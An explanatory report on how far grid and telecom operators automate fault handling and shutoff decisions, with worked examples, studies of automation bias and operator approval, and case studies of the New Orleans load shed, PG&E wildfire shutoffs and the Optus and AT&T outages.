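TM Forum's target for Level 4 fault management covers everything from identifying a fault to verifying the repair. The hypothetical case below also includes an evaluation and a rollback, as NBN Co's system does.

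A card starts losing data in a router that connects 20 radio sites to the rest of the network. Each site raises three alarms and the router raises two, so the operations centre receives 62. The software groups them into one incident because they started within seconds of each other and all the sites depend on the same router. Under an older system, staff might have had to open many separate tickets.

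Next, the software ranks the possible causes. A broken fibre is unlikely because the router still receives a normal light signal. A faulty configuration is also unlikely because nobody has changed the settings since the previous day. Errors on one card are rising, so the software ranks that card first.

The software could restart the card, which might clear the fault but would disconnect all 20 sites for three minutes, or move their traffic to a backup route, which would keep them connected. Before moving the traffic, it has to check that the backup route can carry it. The route has a capacity of 10 gigabits per second and already carries 3. At night the 20 sites need 4, making a total of 7, so the change is safe. In the evening they would need 8, and the total of 11 would overload the route. The software would then have to move only some of the traffic, try the restart or refer the decision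 to a person.

The software saves the existing routing, sends the new commands and checks for lost data, active alarms and congestion on the backup route. If the change has made matters worse, it restores the old routing and passes the incident to staff. Rollback undoes only the software's own change, so a technician still has to replace the faulty card.

Unlike FLISR, telecom software can sometimes complete the repair as well, for example when a restart clears the fault.

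### What staff still do

TM Forum's Level 4 target is to automate every phase of fault handling except necessary site visits, a category that includes the review of high-risk commands. That review is a reserved decision in the strict sense. But the target does not define "high-risk", and no operator appears to have published a list of network changes that need sign-off. Two companies could describe their systems in the same terms even if one required approval for almost every routing change and the other for very few. PG&E's rules for disabling FLISR are much more specific about when automation has to stop.

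Staff also handle cases outside the standard flow. TM Forum's design includes a software assistant that alerts them when they need to take over (a handback). TeckNexus, a research firm that tracks 50 operators, found that none had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

Staff may still have to handle more incidents than TM Forum's targets suggest. One target is to automate at least 90% of "sub-scenarios", or kinds of fault. If a network has ten kinds of fault, the operator can meet this target by automating nine of them. But if the tenth accounts for half of all incidents, staff still have to deal with that half.

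Changes that cross network domains are harder to automate. The radio network, the transport network that links its sites, and the core that directs calls and data often have different suppliers and teams. In the router example, moving traffic helps the radio sites but could slow service for other customers on the backup route. TM Forum's roadmap starts in 2025–2027 with agents that work within one domain and leaves more complex work by several cooperating agents until 2028–2030.

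A mistake at one radio site affects the surrounding area, but a mistake in core routing could disconnect customers across the country and break the connection the software needs to send the rollback command. Bain gives network change management an average score of only 1.9, which it attributes to old support systems, equipment from several suppliers and data spread across departments.

These are mostly limits of current technology, not decisions that operators have permanently reserved for people. TM Forum includes core network changes among its targets for 2025–2027, and the Saudi operator stc says automatic execution has removed 80% of the manual interruptions in its change process. Review of high-risk commands could remain after the technical problems are solved, because it depends on company policy.

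Field repair will probably stay with people for longer. TM Forum mentions robots for site visits only at Level 5, and only in principle. At Level 4, it aims for technicians to finish the job in one visit, with instructions from a software assistant instead of a colleague in the operations centre. The technician still does the physical work, but software may choose the part to replace and the order of the steps.

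John Harrington of the equipment maker Nokia told Agile Telco (2026) that security may always benefit from human oversight, because it requires judgement about context and mistakes can expose customer data or break regulations.

### Faster repairs, according to operators

The companies that have installed these systems report large improvements. All the results below are self-reported.

| Operator | Claimed result | Baseline |
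|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Average time to resolve faults and complaints down 30% | No starting time or year given |
| China Mobile | 80% fewer major network faults | No starting number given |
| Telkomsel, Indonesia | Repair time improved by 6%, lost wireless traffic down 12.6% | Regional trial, no starting values given |
| stc, Saudi Arabia | Time to narrow down the source of a fault cut from 2 hours to 15 minutes | Starting time given, number of faults not given |

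The 30% figure and the Telkomsel results come from a TM Forum report, as summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). China Mobile attributes its shorter repair times to reaching Level 4 in its operations centres, and claims to need over 30% less labour for back-end operations and maintenance.

Average repair time can fall by 30% even if some kinds of fault take as long to fix as before. Suppose an operator has 80 faults that staff can fix remotely in 30 minutes and 20 that need a four-hour field repair. The average is 72 minutes. If software cuts the remote repairs to three minutes, the average falls by 30%, to 50.4 minutes, but customers who need a field repair still wait four hours. Judging China Mobile's result would require separate repair times for each kind of fault and evidence that the mix of faults stayed the same.

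The 80% reduction in major faults is weak evidence for the benefits of Level 4 because China Mobile reported it before reaching Level 4 overall. The 2024 blueprint lists the reduction next to an overall level of 3.2 for 2023. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* (2025), a TM Forum announcement, repeats the figure and describes the company as "nearing" Level 4. Automation may well have reduced faults, but new equipment or better maintenance could also have contributed.

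### Two Level 4 scenarios in a manual network

Suppose an operator has Level 4 validation for saving energy in its radio network and for handling radio faults, while people do everything else by hand. The operator can correctly claim Level 4 for those two scenarios, but calling the whole network Level 4 would be misleading.

The right grade for a whole network is less obvious. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) says its approach can grade "a network, or part of a network". If an operator has 100 scenarios, two at Level 4 and 98 at Level 0, the simple average is 0.08. If those two scenarios account for 30% of the work, the average weighted by workload is 1.2. The weighted average better reflects how much work staff still do, but it depends on how the operator measures work. Reporting each scenario's grade and share of the workload would be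 more useful than either average.

In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Gabriele Di Piazza of the software company Blue Planet argues that automating one function is not Level 4, which should cover several layers of the network. TM Forum's table is less strict, because it applies Level 4 to selected scenarios. Its written definition is closer to his view, since it describes Level 4 as working in a complicated environment that crosses domains. NBN Co's validation covers a single service on one type of network, although the company's agent can trace causes across domains.

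Manual work between two automated scenarios can also cancel out much of the benefit. If the radio software takes one minute to trace a fault to the transport network, but the transport team needs two hours to approve and make the change, customers wait 121 minutes even though the radio scenario can still score 4.0.

### Inflated grades and a better test

Fierce Network reports that TM Forum has concluded its own evaluation tool is too subjective and too high-level. The question about alarm filters shows how answers can be subjective. An operator may use software with filtering rules that the supplier's engineers wrote years ago. The operator's staff never touch the rules, so they might answer A because filtering is automatic, while a stricter evaluator might answer B because people wrote the rules. With the points assumed earlier, this changes the overall score by only 0.05, but if every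 question were open to the same dispute, the network could score either 3.0 or 4.0.

Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet also accuses operators of exaggerating. He told Fierce Network that operators publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4, while one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells network automation and has an interest in persuading operators that they need more of it. Anderson doesn't name the carrier, so nobody can check the example. Still, his complaint is consistent with Qian's warning about self-assessment, which came from an operator.

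TM Forum is working on improvements to the tool, but Fierce Network gives no details. In another discussion, described in TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*, participants wanted operators to support Level 4 claims with measured repair times, energy use and service availability. Qian would also measure whether customers' experience has improved and how often people use the automated functions.

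Those measurements would make it harder to claim a false benefit, but they wouldn't show who makes the decisions, because a well-staffed operations centre could repair faults as quickly as an automated one. Operators could show this by publishing how many faults software resolved alone, how many remedies a person approved or refused, and how many cases the software handed back.

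## Whether approving a recommendation amounts to deciding

In approval mode nothing happens until a person accepts the software's proposal, so a company can say that a person made the decision. But the click alone doesn't show much. A better test is whether the operator would have refused if the proposal had been bad. The argument that operators in approval mode pass this test has four premises:

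1. The operator sees what the software sees.
2. The operator has time to check the proposal.
3. The operator can tell a bad proposal from a good one.
4. The operator is free to refuse.

If any of these four premises is false, the operator may approve a bad proposal just as they would a good one. The operator therefore decides only if all four hold. Even then, the operator may not bother to check a proposal, so approving it may still not be a real decision.

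### Seeing what the software sees

Operators often have information that the software lacks. Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016) observed the control rooms of Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility, for *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, a study by the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. During an unplanned outage, operators followed alarms, radio calls from crews, phone calls from customers, weather reports and their colleagues' conversations. A crew might report a second broken pole while the switching software still shows only one fault.

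In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator who has to check a computer's decisions has been given an impossible task. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

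For many grid decisions, checking a plan is easier than finding one. An engineer can see whether a proposed switching plan overloads a line, but can't easily tell whether a better plan existed. The engineer's approval can therefore be a real decision about safety, even though the software has in effect decided the question of cost.

An operator who sees the same data as the software may make the same errors, unless a crew or another instrument contradicts that data. A recommendation can also influence where people look. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is about people such as judges and doctors, argues that a person can keep formal responsibility while the system shifts their attention and confidence.

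### Time to check

Suppose an operator has to accept a proposal within five minutes, and a proper check takes four. One operator can check one proposal. If six arrive together during a storm, the operator has to accept or refuse the other five unchecked. In general, the number of proposals that *m* operators can check is

$$k = m \left\lfloor \frac{T}{c} \right\rfloor$$

where *T* is the time allowed, *c* is the time per check, and the brackets mean rounding down. Checking all six would take six operators, a 24-minute deadline or a check that lasts only 50 seconds. Otherwise, the most important decision left to the operator is which proposal to check.

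An experiment at PNNL gives some idea of realistic times. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT, an assistant that uses a neural network to recommend remedies for the problems that losing a line or transformer would cause. The study had one pilot participant, who worked through seven simulated problems on a model grid, with and without the assistant.

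The participant was slower with the ACAT assistant on four of the seven problems, and solved one of the others from memory. Excluding that one, the average time was about nine minutes with ACAT and just under eight without it. These times include carrying out the remedy. The operations manual used in the study allowed 15 minutes to correct the most serious low-voltage problems, so one person facing two problems of average length at once would not have finished the second in time. The longest run with ACAT took 918 seconds, slightly more than 15 minutes.

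The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant, and the participant got faster with practice. Still, the result does not support ERCOT's expectation that recommendations will help operators decide faster. The participant said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem unaided. One reason was that ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name. A finished product could easily fix that.

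It is less clear that a lack of time makes people defer to software. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis in pathology, found that time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. The errors people made by following wrong advice did seem to be more severe under time pressure.

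When NESO dispatches batteries in bulk, engineers can decide whether the total is right and whether any unit looks too expensive, but the optimiser selects most of the individual units.

### Telling a bad proposal from a good one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

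Burnham and colleagues tested how operators respond to FLISR proposals. In the summer of 2016, six Green Mountain Power operators each worked through five simulated outages in random order, on a model of part of their own network. Oracle's software was set up to propose a switching plan in only three of the outages. A former operator played the field crews over the phone.

In most cases, the operators used the proposed plan only as a guide for switching manually. Many disagreed with part of the plan for the outage that took longest to restore, and some sent crews to switches they could have operated remotely. They were not approving everything by habit. However, none of them had used this software at work, and they might become less cautious as they got used to it.

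In one trial, a software error produced a plan from a different scenario, which called for switching in a place that had nothing to do with the outage. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice. The researchers had not planned this, so the trial shows that an operator can accept a badly wrong plan, but not how often that happens. Their list of discarded trials suggests that the operator was one of the three they had rated as experts.

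The only operator who was both an expert and familiar with that part of the network was slower than average on every outage. This person made sure to understand each proposal, but also struggled with the software. A novice was faster than average every time. With six participants, this is weak evidence that careful checking slows operators down.

Burnham and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that under stressful conditions a person working manually "always outperforms the automation". Their experiment cannot show this, because they did not test fully automatic switching and the outages with proposed plans were different from those without. They also modelled a storm in which an operator who waits does better than one who accepts FLISR's plans immediately, but they made up the switching times.

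Larger experiments on grid operators are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, so most of the evidence on automation bias comes from other fields. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. *Stuck on Suggestions* put the frequency of automation bias at about 7% and concluded that it was not the main bias affecting the participants' judgement.

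This is good news for control rooms, whose operators are experts with a strong reason to care about the result. But even a low rate matters if one wrong approval can cut off a city. The rate will also vary with the task and the screen design, so the 7% figure may not apply to switching.

Refusing advice doesn't prove good judgement either. On one of PNNL's problems, the participant found a remedy that worked in a trial calculation, then left out a step when applying it to the simulated grid, sure it was unnecessary. The grid remained outside its limits. A fair test therefore has to count bad proposals accepted and good proposals refused separately. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are bad. An operator who accepts everything is right 90 times. Another, who refuses eight of the bad proposals and seven of the good ones, is right 91 times. Their scores are almost equal, although the second operator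 stopped eight bad proposals and the first stopped none.

### Less practice and harder cases

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave operators the rest, which tends to include the unusual cases. Operators also lose the routine work that kept them in practice. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

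Supervision does little to maintain those skills. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. She also warns that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on what they learned while running it manually, which their successors will lack. An operator hired after a utility automates its feeders may never have worked out a restoration plan without help, and so would have little basis for judging the software's plan.

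Bainbridge's paper is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, and its argument rests on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. She made an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice. Many control rooms today are probably like this. Her argument applies best to a network where automation nearly always works, and she concluded that such a system may need the greatest investment in training.

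### Freedom to refuse

Participants in both grid experiments could ignore the software without consequences, but operators on a real shift may face consequences for refusing a recommendation. If an operator rejects a FLISR plan to look for a better one, the outage may pass the five-minute threshold and count against the utility. In Great Britain, passing over a cheaper battery may show up in the skip rate. Approving a mediocre plan usually attracts less attention, so an operator who wants to avoid questions has a reason to accept it.

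Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators could refuse automation, but only when nobody was watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, and whether accountability increases or reduces the bias may depend on what people have to justify. If operators must justify every refusal but no approvals, they have an incentive to approve. Asking them to justify a random sample of both would be fairer.

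### When the software hands control back

When software hands back control, the operator usually gets a problem that the software could not solve. According to Bainbridge, people who control a process manually have a mental picture of it that includes predictions and earlier conclusions as well as current readings. This picture takes time to build, and she observed that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has only been supervising software may have to act without that picture.

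At that pace, a transmission operator would spend all of the 15 minutes that the manual in PNNL's study allowed for serious voltage problems just working out the state of the grid again. A feeder is easier because a dead section of line does not usually get worse while the dispatcher thinks, and only a few switches matter. This may be why Chattanooga's dispatchers could generally restore power within two to three minutes on circuits where automation had not acted.

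One of PNNL's problems resembled a handback, because the program that normally analyses possible failures could not find a solution. The participant took 9 minutes 20 seconds without ACAT and 12 minutes 26 seconds with it. Both times were within 15 minutes, but the participant was expecting a problem and had nothing else to do.

In real operation, control can return to operators several times in a short period. Burnham and colleagues measured how much of the work on the Vermont grid was automatic over 31 days. After about five days of steady, highly automated operation, a snowstorm arrived, and the level of automation swung repeatedly between high and low as operators and software took turns restoring power. Operators therefore had to work out the state of the network several times, just after a period when they had little reason to keep track of it.

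Automation can also delay the handback by hiding a fault. A controller that keeps compensating for a failing component makes everything look normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor unusual trends. She ruled out human takeover for failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response to such a failure is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable.

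### Remedies for empty approval

One remedy is to make operators explain their approval, or record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* mentions such "cognitive forcing" designs as attempts to reduce overreliance, but gives no results for them. They may not work. Bainbridge pointed out that people can fill in a log without noticing what the numbers mean, and cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. An explanation also takes time. If it adds two minutes to the four-minute check, the operator can no longer check even one proposal within five minutes.

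Offering several plans at least prevents operators from just pressing OK. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for transmission control rooms that presents several plans for relieving congestion and leaves operators in full control. The paper raises the question of whether such tools improve people's decisions and learning, but does not test this on operators. Checking three plans at four minutes each would take 12 minutes, so this approach suits planning better than emergencies.

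Simulator drills address the loss of practice. When PNNL's participant repeated three problems without the assistant, the participant's times fell by 59% to 68%. Much of the improvement probably came from remembering the answers, which would not help with a new fault. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions run out. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. Drills could also include deliberately bad proposals, but doing this on a live system would be a mistake because operators would learn to distrust it.

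Companies can also limit what the software may propose, so that there are fewer bad plans to catch. Bainbridge preferred checking an action's effects to checking its exact sequence of steps, because several sequences may be safe. ACAT recommended load shedding too often, and the participant solved all seven problems without it, so a rule against proposing it would have removed a lot of bad advice. But Wenskovitch and colleagues describe a case where load shedding is the correct answer, because voltage would otherwise collapse and the only nearby generator is not enough. A total ban would hide that answer from the operator. A better rule might allow the software to propose load shedding only after it has ruled out the alternatives.

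Finally, the software could act automatically unless an operator vetoes it. In the storm example, the operator would still check one proposal, but the other five would go ahead without waiting for approval. Whether that is better depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose 95% of unchecked plans are good, and each good plan saves 6,000 customer-minutes (six minutes for each of 1,000 customers). Acting without approval is then worthwhile on average if a bad plan loses less than 114,000 customer-minutes (0.95 × 6,000 ÷ 0.05). This calculation should never be applied to a plan that could electrocute a line worker.

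When people can only veto a plan, it is clearer that the software is deciding, but Bainbridge's evidence on attention suggests that they will be poor at using the veto after a long quiet period. The company would have to rely mainly on limits built into the software to stop a bad plan.

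## Decisions to shut off supply or service

A protective trip disconnects faulty or overloaded equipment, as when a relay opens a breaker because a tree has fallen on the line. A deliberate shutdown disconnects something that works, to prevent a larger harm elsewhere. For example, a control room might cut off a neighbourhood with sound lines to keep a distant transmission line within its limit.

Automatic systems can shut off power supply or telecom service without a person acting at the time. Under-frequency relays disconnect customers whose own lines are working because the grid as a whole is short of power. Engineers chose those customers and the trigger in advance, so the shutdown is deliberate even though it is automatic. Operators also order disconnections themselves, and comparing these with the automatic ones helps show what the person contributes.

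### Load shedding by relay and by order

Because frequency is practically the same across an interconnected grid, a relay can detect a grid-wide power shortage from one local measurement. But frequency gives little sign of a shortage confined to one city.

New Orleans had a shortage of that kind on 25 May 2025. In Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025), Todd Hillman of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the region's reliability coordinator, explains that there was enough power elsewhere but no way to get it to the city. A tornado in March had disabled one of the four major lines into the area. Eight generating units had broken down or shut down unexpectedly, six of them in the previous five days, and four more were out for planned maintenance, according to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025).

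MISO's study that day found that if a certain 500 kV line failed, a 230 kV line could become so overloaded that outages would cascade. Entergy, the local utility, describes MISO's procedure in its *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025). When MISO's model shows that a failure would push a line above 125% of its emergency rating, MISO allows 15 minutes to study whether the outages would spread. If it can't finish the study in time, it assumes they would. The grid must then usually be back within its limits in 30 minutes.

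| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:59 pm | MISO declares a transmission emergency |
| 4:20 pm | MISO orders Entergy to cut 500 MW "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas" |
| 4:25 pm | Entergy asks about its rerouting plan and learns that MISO now rejects it |
| 4:33 pm | Entergy's distribution control centre starts cutting off feeders |
| 4:39 pm | With 75 MW off, Entergy's transmission control centre takes over |
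| 4:53 pm | The forecast overload falls below 125% |
| 5:50 pm | MISO begins to allow restoration |
| 10:41 pm | All of Entergy's customers have power again |

MISO supplied the forecast and gave the order, while Entergy chose which customers to cut off and opened the breakers. Entergy had proposed rerouting power three days before the shutoff, and just before 1 pm on the day of the shutoff, MISO said that this would eliminate the problem. By the time MISO gave the order, its model, which covers a wider area than Entergy's, showed that rerouting would cause voltage problems. Entergy's operators carried out the order even though their own software still showed that rerouting would work.

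The order was also vague. MISO had not listed any substations, and another company, Cleco, controls the supply in Slidell. Entergy's transmission staff passed the order on word for word, as they believed the rules required, and were unsure whether they could question it.

Entergy ranks its feeders every year by how critical their customers are to public safety. In a normal load shed, the distribution control centre uses a software tool that cuts off the least critical feeders first and rotates the outages. But when 500 MW had to be cut in one area to relieve an overload, the tool did not include that much load there. The distribution operators cut 75 MW in six minutes, and at that rate 500 MW would have taken 40 minutes. The transmission operators told them to stop and opened larger breakers themselves, looking for lines that would relieve the overload most without making the grid less stable.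 This was much faster, but it did not follow the feeder ranking.

Entergy reports a total of 33 minutes, counted from the order. Counted from MISO's study, which MISO dates to 4:00 pm, the total is 53 minutes, and the half hour expired at 4:30 pm, three minutes before the first customer lost power.

An alternative would have been to wait for the 500 kV line to fail and have an automatic scheme cut off customers at that moment. Most of the time the line would not fail and nobody would lose power. Whether it is better to shed load in advance depends partly on the probability *p* of the failure. If the order cuts off *L* megawatts for *t* hours, and a cascade would cut off *X* megawatts for *T* hours, then shedding first reduces the expected loss of supply when

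$$p > \frac{L\,t}{X\,T}$$

Entergy cut off 458 MW. If a cascade would have cut off 1,000 MW for the same length of time, the order made sense only if the chance of a cascade was above 46%. If a cascade would have cut off ten times as much load as Entergy did, for ten times as long, a chance above 1% was enough. Cascades can be that bad, so the order may well have been right. MISO's procedure, however, calls for judging whether the outages would spread and exceed 1,000 MW, without estimating the probability.

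An automatic scheme would have needed a design, tests and a list of customers to disconnect. Entergy had none of these for this failure, because its network doesn't need such limits in its normal configuration. Engineers had known about the tornado damage for two months, but had only a few days to react to most of the generator failures.

Entergy calls such events extremely rare, and its only earlier one of this kind since joining MISO was in 2014. But Louisiana had another load shed on 26 April 2025, a month before the one in New Orleans, in the northwestern area that a different regional coordinator, SPP, oversees (SPP, 2025).

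### Fast-trip settings and wildfire shutoffs

Californian utilities have an automatic and a human way of preventing power lines from starting wildfires. The automatic way uses fast-trip settings, which cut the power within a tenth of a second of something touching the line. The California Public Utilities Commission notes in *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)* that nobody can warn customers of these outages. These outages are protective trips, because the line has an actual fault.

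People decide when the settings apply. PG&E said in 2022 that its meteorologists and operations staff assessed the fire risk on more than 1,000 circuits every day and switched the settings on when the risk was high. San Diego Gas & Electric turns on its version remotely when it forecasts extreme fire weather.

The settings now cover 44,000 miles of PG&E's lines and 2 million customers. PG&E reports that reportable ignitions on those lines in high-risk districts were 65% lower in 2024 than the 2018–2020 average. The company also cleared trees and buried lines over that period, so the settings probably account for only part of the drop.

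The settings also caused more frequent and longer outages for customers in the Sierra foothills in the first summer. PG&E admitted this when it returned the circuits to normal after rain in November, according to YubaNet's *PG&E reverts settings on fast trip feature* (2021). The regulator's president had already called the company's handling of the settings "extremely concerning" in a letter quoted by Lookout Santa Cruz. People decided when to switch the automation off, as they had decided when to switch it on, and the decision also depended on the weather.

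A preventive shutoff, which PG&E calls a Public Safety Power Shutoff, disconnects a line that has no fault. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026), on a shutoff of 15 July 2026, explains the procedure. The company considers a shutoff only if several conditions coincide, including sustained wind above 19 mph, relative humidity below 30% and very dry vegetation. A machine-learning model trained on about 650,000 past outages then estimates the chance that the weather will cause an outage at each place and hour. Another model estimates the chance that such an outage would start a fire. Multiplying the two gives the probability of an ignition:

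$$P(\text{ignition}) = P(\text{outage}) \times P(\text{ignition} \mid \text{outage})$$

If a line has a 2% chance of an outage and an outage has a 5% chance of starting a fire, the chance of a fire is 0.1%. PG&E multiplies this by the probability that a fire would become large or catastrophic. It raises the result where inspectors have found defects or dangerous trees that crews haven't yet dealt with, then compares it with a threshold. A line can also qualify for a shutoff when an ignition is unlikely, if simulated fires there spread quickly with flames more than 10 feet long.

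One input to the ignition model is whether fast-trip settings are on. This automatic scheme lowers the estimated risk, so people should have to shut off fewer lines.

Before the decision, a Risk-Benefit Tool calculates the ratio of the expected harm from a fire to the expected harm from an outage. It estimates deaths from an outage using earlier blackouts, including the 2003 blackout in New York, and deaths from a fire using simulations. It adds costs on both sides and gives extra weight to vulnerable customers. A ratio above one supports the shutoff. In July, all 24 distribution circuits under consideration had ratios above one. PG&E warns that its simulations cover only the first eight hours of a fire and can badly understate the damage, so staff may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one.

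At PG&E, the Meteorologist-in-Charge summarises the forecasts for the Officer-in-Charge, who decides whether to shut off power. The emergency centre then gives the control rooms the list of circuits and devices, as set out in the company bulletin *Public Safety Power Shut-Off for Distribution and Transmission Electric Facilities* (2019).

| | New Orleans, May 2025 | PG&E, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
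| Forecast | MISO's grid model | Weather, ignition and fire models |
| Recommendation | None separate from the order | Meteorologist-in-Charge |
| Order | MISO | Officer-in-Charge |
| Execution | Entergy's control rooms | PG&E's control rooms |
| From first alert to order | 21 minutes | 42 hours |

It is hard to tell how much the officer decides. According to a diagram in PG&E's report, the company turns off the power if a line meets any of the main criteria, but according to the text beside it, no single threshold requires a shutoff and the company "may need to" act. PG&E warned 7,790 customers before the July shutoff but cut off only 5,186, after its staff had switched from forecasts to live observations for the last 12 hours. The reduction could reflect judgement, or the same thresholds applied to better data.

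Utilities would prefer to rely on fast-trip settings alone because customers would lose power for much less time. In a rough example, a 20-hour preventive shutoff of a circuit with 1,000 customers during a windstorm causes 20,000 customer-hours of outage. If the power stays on with fast-trip settings, and there is a 20% chance of a fault that causes a four-hour outage, the expected total is 800 customer-hours. But if the settings prevent only 65% of ignitions, about a third of the fires would still start, and in a strong dry wind one fire may destroy a town. PG&E considered disabling the reclosers and clearing more vegetation in July and concluded that these measures would not reduce the risk enough.

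A preventive shutoff can also interfere with other automation. PG&E (2022) warns in its shutoff procedure that a shutoff may affect fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) schemes. As with load shedding, the software must not reverse the disconnection.

### Turning the power back on

A line that has been shut off carries no current that could reveal damage, so crews inspect it after a windstorm before anyone re-energises it. PG&E's report on the shutoff of 17–18 May 2026 lists three cases of damage and one hazard. Crews found nothing after the July shutoff. On average, supply returned about three hours after the weather cleared in May and 3.6 hours after it cleared in July. The clean inspection in July does not show that the shutoff was a mistake, because the decision rested on a probability, and one storm is not enough to test it.

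The physical damage was outside New Orleans, but restoring power in the city still took nearly six hours after the danger had passed. MISO told the utilities when they could reconnect customers, and the utilities closed the breakers in stages because reconnecting everyone at once could have brought the overload back.

Restarting a completely dead grid needs even more care. Suppose one 100 MW generator, with the 5% droop described earlier, supplies a small section of the grid. Connecting a 10 MW neighbourhood lowers the frequency by 0.3 Hz. Connecting 40 MW lowers it by 1.2 Hz, which could trigger the under-frequency relays and disconnect customers again. So operators have to reconnect customers in small blocks and add generation in between. This is one reason restoration after the Iberian blackout took so much longer than the collapse.

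### Telecom equipment that disconnects itself

Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom company, lost its whole network at 4:05 am on 8 November 2023, according to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. About 10 million customers lost service. BTW Media's *Optus and the outage that made emergency calling a carrier accountability test* summarises the regulator's explanation. A routine software upgrade in an upstream network, run by Optus's parent company Singtel, changed traffic's route. Optus's core routers received so much new routing information that it exceeded the supplier's preset safety limits, and the routers isolated themselves.

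A limit of this kind makes sense for a single router, which might otherwise crash. But when many routers have the same limit and receive the same information, they all disconnect together. Cascading line trips can black out a power grid in much the same way.

The network was largely back by 4 pm. The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* reports that the chief executive conceded the network "should have coped". Optus reconfigured its gateway routers so that large routing changes would no longer spread through the network. It kept the automation but changed the conditions that trigger the limits.

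The worst consequence was that people could not reach emergency services. The regulator counted 2,145 people affected in this way. *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024) reports that the Senate inquiry put the number of calls at around 2,700. The figures are compatible because some people would have called more than once.

A mobile phone that cannot find its own network can use another company's for an emergency call. But if a mast keeps transmitting after losing its connection to the core network, nearby phones may stay attached to it even though it can't connect the call. To prevent this, masts can stop transmitting when they lose that connection, which is called "wilting". Richard Bean, who led the official review of the Optus outage, needed extra time after Optus sent new information about its wilting arrangements, according to the Australian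 Government.

Wilting is a good candidate for automatic mode. A mast without a core connection is of little use, so switching it off loses almost nothing, while every minute of delay may block an emergency call. The main risk is that a false reading shuts off a working mast. A short wait to confirm that the connection is gone would reduce that risk. A person in a control room would face much the same risk, because they would have to rely on much the same reading.

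Bean made 18 recommendations to the Australian Government. The changes that followed include requiring telecom companies to share real-time information during outages and creating a body to oversee the emergency number, according to ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024).

A nationwide outage at the US operator AT&T on 22 February 2024 began with a human error. Staff made a network change with a misconfigured piece of equipment at 2:42 am, and the outage started three minutes later, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. The network entered "protect mode" and disconnected every device to keep the fault from affecting other services. This automatic shutdown was deliberate, since it cut off phones that were working. It blocked more than 92 million calls and over 25,000 attempts to reach emergency services,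 according to a Reuters story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024).

Rolling back the change took almost two hours, but restoring full service took at least 12. The registration systems could not handle so many devices trying to reconnect, according to the official report quoted in Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*. If 125 million devices had each registered once over 12 hours, the average would have been about 2,900 registrations per second.

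Networks also depend on people to arrange a backup before taking equipment out of service. In September 2025, Optus staff left an emergency-call gateway "locked", or restricted, overnight because they had split an upgrade over two nights. The company's review, as quoted by the openly partisan World Socialist Web Site (2025), said they did this "without a traffic diversion" and called the result a "significant drop in resilience". A software check could have blocked the lock until traffic had another route.

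### Who or what decides today

| Decision | Present mode | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect customers when frequency falls too far | Automatic | Only seconds are available |
| Order load shedding to prevent a forecast overload | Advisory: software forecasts, people order | The danger depends on place and on a model |
| Choose which feeders to cut | Software tool or operator's selection | A yearly ranking exists, but may not fit the order |
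| Trip a faulty line in fire weather | Automatic | A spark needs no longer than that to start a fire |
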